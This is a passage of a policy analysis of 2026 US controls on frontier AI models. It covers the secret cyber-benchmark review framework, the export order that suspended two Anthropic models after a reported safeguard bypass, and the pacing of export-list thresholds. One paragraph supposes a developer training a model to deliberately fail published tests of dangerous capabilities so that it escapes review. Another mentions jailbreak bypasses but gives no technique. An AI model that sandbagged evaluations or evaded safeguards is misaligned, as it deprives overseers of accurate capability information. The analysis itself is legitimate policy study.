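President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create two things. The first was a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was a voluntary framework through which developers could do the following:

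- ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security share the work, with the NSA acting for the Department of War. The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director and several other officials. In context, the phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold, and the order doesn't clearly specify who applies it to a particular model. Most commentators assume that the director does both, which is plausible, since the NSA is the only agency that the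 order singles out for a decision.

Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", who would then have it for some time before the public. The whole delay could therefore be longer than a month. Many reports, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. An earlier draft of the order would have asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, but companies objected that this would slow their releases.

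The order sets no criteria for trusted partners. Its stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, and a separate section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models. Giving defenders early access is sensible because a model that finds security flaws does the most good if they have it before attackers do.

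Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release, so the label "covered frontier model" has no legal force by itself, unlike a place on the Commerce Control List. Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, though, since ten days after the order the Commerce Department used its export powers against two of Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. It also notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short.

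### The framework that companies could not copy

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. Companies had received an earlier draft and sent back changes, but officials didn't let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, found that companies were essentially working from memory. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October.

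Outsiders learned about the framework from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents national-security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which reduces the risk that the released version differs from the one tested.

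The framework also limits employees' access during the review. Nolan reads this as applying to the developer's own staff, who could otherwise keep using an unreleased model inside the company. If so, the restriction is important, because hacks by OpenAI's test agents that summer involved an unreleased model. A review limited to customer access would not have covered that model.

The definition is hard to reconcile with the order, which describes a threshold on a cyber test and does not distinguish between open and closed models. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers, "you know what I mean". That may be enough for four or five companies that speak to officials every week. A smaller company could not tell whether its next model qualified, and firms that missed the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part, according to Semafor's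 *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Leaving out open-weight models excludes Chinese models, the ones Washington worries about most. This matters less than it seems to, because Chinese laboratories were unlikely to volunteer and CAISI can test their models without permission. It tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, though it could do this only after Z.ai had published them. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told companies they were considering including open models. Some American developers of open models worry that the exclusion may lead customers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

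### The dispute over secret tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

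The proposal would be a real improvement at a modest price. But the centres are less independent than it implies, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them. They would be well placed to find a badly designed test, but less able to resist a director who wanted a particular answer. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time, and a 30-day review has little to spare. It would be more practical for the centres to check the tests once or twice a year than to examine every model.

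Adam Conner objects to the rules more than the tests. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would affect AISI, which relies on access to American models for much of its work. Others with different political views have also criticized the scheme. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank expects something more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach, and Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to take over.

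There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, because a developer can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain the answers, and raise its score without much improving its ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it trailed by 36. The developer placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This doesn't prove that the model was trained on the answers, because PortBench tests a different skill, translating programs from one language to another, and GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at it.

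A developer that wants to avoid a review could also train its model to fail the published tests of dangerous capabilities while leaving most of the underlying skill intact, much as Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the export thresholds. Publishing a detailed test would also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most and, by omission, which ones they haven't thought of.

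These arguments justify keeping the tasks secret, and perhaps the exact pass level, but not the framework. The order itself classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) raised this, a White House official answered that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. That is true, but it doesn't justify withholding the framework. An attacker would learn almost nothing from knowing how a company applies for review, how long the review lasts, who may appeal, or what makes a hospital a trusted partner.

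In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explained its testing method without revealing the questions. It described its private tests in general terms and gave scores, error margins and budgets. An outside expert can use that information to argue that a budget was too small or a comparison unfair. The NSA could report its cyber tests the same way, at least for models already on sale, and put the most sensitive results in a classified annex.

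Secrecy would be a bigger problem if BIS ever wanted to add the NSA's threshold to the control list. A developer in a voluntary scheme can ask whether its model is covered and wait for an answer, but an exporter has to know what is controlled before shipping. BIS could publish the names of the models that crossed the threshold and keep the test secret. Exporters would then only have to check a name, though BIS would have to decide how much a customer could retrain a listed model before it counted as a new one.

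## Emergency control of a single model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put an export control on two named AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through a private letter sent only to the company. No control list covered the models, and adding an entry would have taken months. By midnight nobody in the world could use either model. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, with most of the legal questions still open.

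### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block that kind of work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's staff, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had approved the release.

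Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way past the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or release either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement had no end date. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

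Americans didn't need a licence, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its engineers then met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions. He left it in place for Fable 5 until 30 June, when he withdrew the whole order. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

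### How dangerous the bypass was

The government has not published its evidence, so its case is known mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a bypass that gave a user the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Separately, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China.

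Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order blocked only abilities that attackers could get elsewhere, and the ability Amazon reported would probably have failed BIS's own test of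 foreign availability.

But officials on 12 June also had to consider whether Fable's safeguards had other gaps. Those safeguards were all that separated the public from the abilities of Mythos, and a gap found within three days of release gave some reason to expect more. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, though nobody had by the end of June. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon had demonstrated, but it doesn't show how close anyone was to a more serious bypass.

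### An "is informed" letter on two legal grounds

The June order was an *"is informed" letter*. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item or recipient, without issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it publishes a wider restriction. One example is the April 2025 letter to Nvidia about the H20. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it applied to every foreign person.

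Lutnick cited two powers. One is the interim-control power in Section 1758, which lets the department restrict an emerging technology before it has written a full rule, "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (FindLaw's text of the statute). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department had never before used this power against a commercially available AI model. The power has no geographical limit, which suited a worldwide order. But it applies to technology that the agencies have already identified through the section's ordinary process, which involves several departments and lets the public comment. There is no public sign that they had done this for either model.

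The other power comes from a rule on military-intelligence end users, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021). It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item under its rules, without earlier identification, if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military's intelligence service will get the item. But the rule covers only some countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the rule extends to a few other states such as Iran, but it doesn't mention Canada or France.

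Each power therefore lacks what the other supplies, and it is far from clear that citing both together removes the limits of either.

### Whether remote use is an export

Both powers cover only exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order's legal basis also depends on whether Anthropic does any of these when it answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

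The case for controlling the weights is the strongest, because they are the technology itself and a foreign employee who handles them clearly receives it. Customers never have access to the weights, so an order limited to them would not have affected the public, but it would have locked out some of the engineers needed to repair the safeguards.

The export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something. If Fable gave a user instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and the user would have received them. That is a reasonable argument for requiring licenses for some answers, but not for answers such as help with a tax form. Lutnick's order also applied to the models rather than to particular outputs, and Mayer Brown points out that he identified no controlled item that the models were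 needed to make or use.

The argument for controlling access alone is the weakest, and the order depends on it most. BIS's three advisory opinions treated using software remotely as a service. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS added in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department can point to distillation in reply. Its better point seems to be that the opinions date from a time when rented software was used for work like accounting and didn't write exploits. An agency may change how it reads its own rules, but it ought to explain why, and Lutnick gave Anthropic no explanation.

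The pending Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January, is only modest evidence that BIS lacks the power to control remote access, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. BIS's later rule on rented chips doesn't resolve whether it has that power, since the rule works by licensing the chips themselves.

Anthropic had a plausible defence, according to Harvard Law Review, in the exemption for published software, because Fable was so widely available. That defence looks doubtful, because the public could use Fable but not obtain a copy. The government might have done no better under sanctions law, which already covers some cloud services for Russia, because the statute bars controls on "informational materials", and these arguably include a chatbot's answers.

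On balance, the order was probably lawful for foreign staff who had access to the weights and doubtful for nearly everyone else it affected.

### Notice, review and worldwide reach

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had followed Section 1758's requirements for interagency review and public notice, and if not, what allowed it to skip them. It also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would end the order.

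Kessler partly answered this at the July hearing, saying that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter.

This answer is sound for the military-intelligence rule but weak for Section 1758, whose interim controls depend on a process that includes other agencies. The department cannot reasonably use Section 1758 to justify the order's worldwide reach while using the military-intelligence rule to justify the order's lack of review.

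One practical argument for a worldwide order is that an online model's customers can be anywhere and can lie about their location, whereas a chip has a delivery address. If the order had named only China and Russia, an intelligence officer from either country could have opened an account through a company in a third country. That is a good reason to make providers check who their customers are, but a much weaker reason to exclude a known firm in Toronto. Nationality is also a crude test, since an American working for a foreign intelligence service needed no licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk had some factual basis but calls a requirement covering every foreign person "without precedent".

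A court may never decide whether the order was lawful. Legion, an American legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it, according to The Next Web (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most administrative procedure law. Legion therefore has to show that the order exceeded the department's authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that the department gave no notice. The order was also withdrawn a week after Legion sued, so the judge no longer has an order to vacate.

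### What changed between 12 June and 30 June

| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Licence for any foreign person | No licence for the listed American institutions, their foreign employees or Anthropic's | No licence |
| Fable 5 | Licence for any foreign person | No change | No licence |
| Reason | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Safeguards appropriate for trusted partners | New evaluation of diversion risks, and Anthropic's commitments |
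| Duration | Until BIS revised or rescinded it | The same for everyone else | Commerce may reimpose the requirement |

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and Fable sends the blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

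The Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after this change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That finding supports lifting the order but makes the original decision harder to understand, because the older version had prompted it. The finding and the order don't quite contradict each other, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap. The department would have helped its case by publishing CAISI's results.

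*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic also committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own, more concrete account, the company promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help officials test them. It also offered computing power for government research.

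None of these changes stopped foreigners from using Fable. When Lutnick announced the withdrawal, he referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Yet the model went back on sale worldwide, and the published commitments include no check on nationality, although HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect such data. The officials' main concern was evidently the safeguards. The rule on military intelligence let them act on that concern quickly, but it made them focus on users' nationality, which had little to do with the problem.

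### What speed bought and what it cost

The letter took effect the same day. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the case for stopping the possible export first and arguing about the technical merits afterwards. If the bypass had opened up the full abilities of Mythos, a few days' delay could have let attackers find flaws faster than anyone could repair them. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. In this case the company's servers were an effective chokepoint, because officials could turn the model off by writing to one firm, which they could never do with open weights. But the servers were much less useful for cutting off only some users.

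The order also gave the government bargaining power. The government got a better filter and a promise of earlier access, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review scheme. Some of this might have happened without the order, since Anthropic had worked with official testers for nearly two years.

The harm fell mostly on people who had nothing to do with the bypass. Defenders in the United States and abroad lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. After weeks of negotiation, the EU received an offer of access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Some European lawmakers began to talk about an American "kill switch". Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public, had to withdraw its best product.

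The secrecy also made it hard to dispel suspicion about the government's motives. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that officials singled the company out, because Amazon's report was about Fable. The government had the means to compare Anthropic's models with rival ones, and publishing such a comparison would have answered the suspicion.

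A pause of two or three days was defensible given what officials knew. The remaining fortnight is much harder to justify, because testing whether other models had the same capabilities should have been quick. The process for OpenAI's next release was less disruptive. At the government's request, the company first gave GPT-5.6 only to approved partners, so there was no public service to shut down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still complained that the process was not "optimal".

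Officials could have settled much of what they negotiated in June before any emergency arose.

| Matter | In June 2026 | A possible standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic heard a verbal account | CAISI repeats the finding on rival models within two days and shares the results with the developer |
| Scope | All uses by all foreign persons | Officials start with a wider filter, then limit access to vetted customers, and suspend the model only if both fail |
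| Exemptions | Foreign engineers and listed defenders waited two weeks for Mythos | Both keep access from the start |
| Duration | No end date | The order lapses after 14 days unless other departments agree to renew it |
| Lifting and appeal | No published criteria and no appeal | The order states what would end it and names an official to hear objections |

Officials would also need an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy the technique is to find. By Anthropic's tests, the bypass in the June report would score very low on the first measure. Developers have an interest in low scores, so CAISI should do the scoring even if companies design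 the scale.

If the danger lasted longer than two weeks, BIS could move from a private letter to a public entry. The temporary entry that Mayer Brown suggested would go into a holding category for unlisted items, where BIS put the satellite-image software in 2020. The State and Defense Departments must agree to such an entry, and it expires after a year unless BIS renews it. It would also apply to any developer whose model met the description, so officials would have to decide whether it covered GPT-5.5 too.

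## The annual review and the case for it

A temporary entry for models like Fable 5 would lapse after a year unless BIS renewed it. Most entries on control lists have no such deadline. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) explains that none of the multilateral export-control groups makes its entries expire as a general rule, so an item normally stays listed until a member state proposes a change. A yearly review gives states a fixed occasion to propose one. A year is a reasonable interval for chips and other hardware, but it is already longer than the lead that a control on AI models would protect.

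### How a year runs at Wassenaar and in the EU

A state proposes a change to the Wassenaar lists by filling in a 13-part form. The form sets out the current and proposed wording, the technical justification, the evidence on foreign availability, and a date for reviewing the change. The state usually uploads it to a secure system in early March. The group's secretariat in Vienna then compiles a history of earlier changes to the same part of the list, with the reasons for them.

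National experts consider about 60 proposals in an average year. They agree on some quickly and form technical working groups for the harder ones. At the end of their first two-week session, they poll every state on every proposal. Over the summer they look for wording and figures that everyone can accept, and they meet formally again in the autumn. Agreed proposals go to the plenary, a two-day meeting in early December that takes all the formal decisions. The experts can carry a failed proposal over to the next year, but an unwritten rule requires its sponsor to withdraw and rewrite it after three years.

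The changes must then enter national law. Evans found that this takes no time in countries that simply use the Wassenaar lists and almost a year in some others. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit put its latest list changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026, to take effect on 1 December, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The EU updates its own dual-use list every year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records six amendments between October 2021 and September 2025, with at least one in every calendar year. For the 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) sent documents to the Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted national experts a week later. It adopted the new list on 8 September, and the two institutions had two months to object before the Commission published it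 on 14 November.

The 2026 update carried over decisions that Wassenaar and two other groups made in 2025, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It took effect on 20 November. A state that proposed a change in March 2025 therefore waited more than 20 months for it to become EU law, even if nobody objected.

The Commission can also list items that the international groups failed to agree on, if EU member states support the control. The 2025 update did this, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). This power is useful because a single member can block a change at Wassenaar.

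Neither cycle checks every entry each year. Wassenaar's experts discuss an entry only if a state proposes to change it, so an obsolete entry can survive because no government thinks changing it is worth the effort. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear goods, had no regular review cycle, and by 2010 one of its two lists was largely unchanged since the 1970s. Over the next three years, its members considered about 120 proposed changes in nine official sessions of about a week each, and approved 54.

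### What a reviewer checks

A proper review of a single entry has to answer four questions.

| Question | Evidence to look for | A case where the answer was no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item still dangerous? | Current military uses, test results, incidents | A hacking model that adds nothing to tools attackers already have |
| Is it still scarce? | Foreign products, factory output, downloadable models | Dry-etching machines, once a Chinese company was making them |
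| Can people still measure it? | Whether exporters and inspectors get the same answer; new designs that escape the formula | The H800, a very fast chip with links just slow enough to be legal |
| Is the control still worth its cost? | Licences refused, sales lost, staff hours | An entry under which the agency approves every application |

The hacking model and the last entry are invented. The Wassenaar form covers the first three questions but not the fourth, because the group's selection criteria don't include a test of cost. A national agency has to add that test itself.

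A "no" doesn't always mean the agency should delete the entry. If the item is no longer scarce, a higher threshold may be enough, and if the measure has failed, the entry needs rewriting. The evidence on cost is the easiest to misread. If an agency approves all 300 applications in a year, the control may be producing only paperwork, or the worst buyers may be choosing not to apply. The reviewer should therefore also look at withdrawn applications and at what known buyers of concern did instead.

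Evans adds that a definition must stay usable for at least as long as it takes to change the list. Whoever drafts an entry therefore has to forecast the technology one or two years ahead, which is particularly hard for AI.

### Supercomputers, from 195 to 190,000

The United States has the longest record of revising a computing threshold. In the 1990s it controlled exports of supercomputers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which a sale to a civilian buyer in China or Russia needed a licence. The figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), written for Congress.

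| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Over the ten years the threshold rose 974-fold, on average almost exactly doubling every year. But it rose very unevenly. The 1996 figure stood for three and a half years, and officials then announced five increases in two and a half years. By 2004 many new desktop computers scored more than 7,000 MTOPS, enough to have counted as controlled supercomputers eight years earlier.

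In 1997, Congress tried to make officials justify each increase by requiring the President to report on foreign availability, all the military uses of computers between the old and new levels, and what those uses would mean for national security. The original law also delayed a higher reporting threshold for six months. If computers were doubling in speed every year, they would have become about 40 per cent faster during that time.

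The reports were poor. *Export Controls* (2002), by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the last increase in the table, which began with a letter from an industry coalition. The President's report named ten companies that would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. When the auditors asked in May, only one, Unisys, was making any. Commerce Department officials said they had not done a formal foreign-availability study because industry had made its case informally. The department replied that its review had been thorough but gave the auditors no documents to show this. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, had criticised officials for relying on what manufacturers said they would sell next instead of on actual sales.

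Some forecasting is unavoidable when a rule takes months to change. The mistake was to rely on unchecked forecasts from the firms that wanted the change. The change was probably in the right direction, though. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had found the whole system ineffective because a buyer could link many small uncontrolled computers together. Sixteen of the faster desktops of 2004 came to 192,000 MTOPS on paper. A Defense Department analysis concluded that such a cluster was not comparable to a single large machine. That is true for work where the processors must constantly exchange data, but MTOPS didn't measure that exchange.

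The measure also made extra work for manufacturers. Evans points out that officials had invented it for export control and that no company used it for anything else, so manufacturers had to make separate measurements to learn whether they needed a licence. Officials changed the threshold seven times before they replaced the measure. Wassenaar adopted a new measure in December 2005, and the President set a new formula and threshold the following February, according to GAO (2006).

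### Placing the threshold between two bounds

By the 1996 increase, the government had a better method available. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, proposed deriving the threshold from two other figures.

The lower bound is the most computing power that governments can't realistically keep from a determined buyer. It depends on what foreign countries make, how small the machines are, how many exist, how many dealers sell them and how easily an owner can upgrade one. A threshold below this level burdens honest sellers and stops hardly anyone. The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding of the important military uses that require more than the lower bound. If the threshold is higher, buyers can get a machine for that use without a licence. A cautious government would set the threshold near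 the lower bound, and one more concerned about trade would set it near the upper bound.

For mid-1995, Goodman and his colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a cluster of military research uses starting at about 7,000 and a cluster of operational uses, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. That left room for a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. The 1996 rule set the level for civilian buyers at 7,000, the top of that range. It set the level for military buyers in the same countries at 2,000, well below what Goodman's group considered controllable.

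The study projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. At that pace, uncontrollable computers would overtake the first cluster of uses within about two years and the second before the end of the decade.

When the lower bound rises past one use, the upper bound moves to the next more demanding use, and the control still has a purpose. If no such use remains, no figure can satisfy both conditions, and the authors concluded that the government would have to question the control itself. They suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines or would be by 2000. They recommended keeping a list of the uses that still needed controlled computers, and removing each use once somebody could do the work affordably without such a computer. They also suggested other ways to stay ahead, such as giving American users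 new machines well before foreign users.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the study lacked evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable and did not assess how countries of concern might use them. The study acknowledged that there had not been time for a full survey of military uses. These are good reasons to doubt the study's figures, but not its method, which lets an auditor see exactly which two estimates to challenge.

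The method transfers fairly well to AI models. The lower bound is what the best downloadable model can do, and the upper bound is the easiest serious attack it can't yet carry out. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 fell far short of the best closed models at building complete browser exploits, and an agency could have put a threshold in that gap. By October, Epoch AI had found that the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits. That was a different test, so the result doesn't prove the gap had closed, but a reviewer would have had to measure the gap again after only three months.

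### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose an agency sets a training-compute threshold at *m* times the largest training run so far, and the largest run grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the largest run is *g*<sup>t</sup> times its present size. It reaches the threshold when *g*<sup>t</sup> equals *m*, which gives:

years until the largest run crosses the threshold = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

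Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. The table also includes a slower rate for comparison.

| Threshold as a multiple of today's largest run | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 | *g* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |

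A wide margin adds little time. With *g* at 4, making the threshold ten times higher delays the crossing by only 20 months, slightly less than the time from a Wassenaar proposal in March 2025 to the EU law of November 2026. If a state had proposed a threshold in March 2025 at ten times the largest run so far, developers would have crossed it, or been about to, by the time it took effect.

An entry covers nothing until the leading developer crosses its compute threshold, so that first crossing isn't a failure. The problem comes when many other developers cross it too. If a second group trains models with a tenth of the leader's compute and increases its compute at the same rate, it crosses the threshold 1.7 years later. An entry that officials wrote for one or two laboratories then covers a large part of the industry.

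Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a developer with that much compute could reach the controlled level of ability in a year while staying well below the threshold.

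The two trends require opposite corrections. After a year, an agency would have to raise a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> to keep covering only the largest runs, but lower it to 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to keep covering the same ability. These figures differ by a factor of 11, and both rates may have changed since 2024. The agency therefore has to start its review from the purpose of the entry. It should raise the threshold if it wants to protect a national lead and lower it if it fears a particular ability, although a lower threshold will soon require it to license a great many harmless models as well. This is another reason to use compute only to decide which models to test.

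### A yearly cycle against a three-month lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cyber skills was six to seven months.

Suppose an agency reviews its entry for models every December and sets the threshold at the level of the best closed model. If open-weight models catch up in three months, the entry restricts a capability that only closed models have until March, and for the remaining nine months exporters need licences for a capability that anyone can download. If catching up takes six and a half months, the entry is useful until mid-June and out of date for the rest of the year. If the new threshold also took almost a year to enter national law, as the EU's does after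 a Wassenaar plenary, then under either estimate it would already be out of date when it took effect.

The cyber figure is the better guide for an entry on hacking, because a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still be worse at building exploits. Both figures are averages over many tasks, so a few dangerous abilities might stay scarce for a year or more, and a careful agency would list those. But nobody can know in advance how long an ability will stay scarce, which is a reason to check at least every three months.

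Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200 chips came out roughly two years apart, and a foreign rival has to build factories before it can match them. A yearly review gives officials at least one chance to respond to each generation.

### Expiry dates, triggers and continuous review

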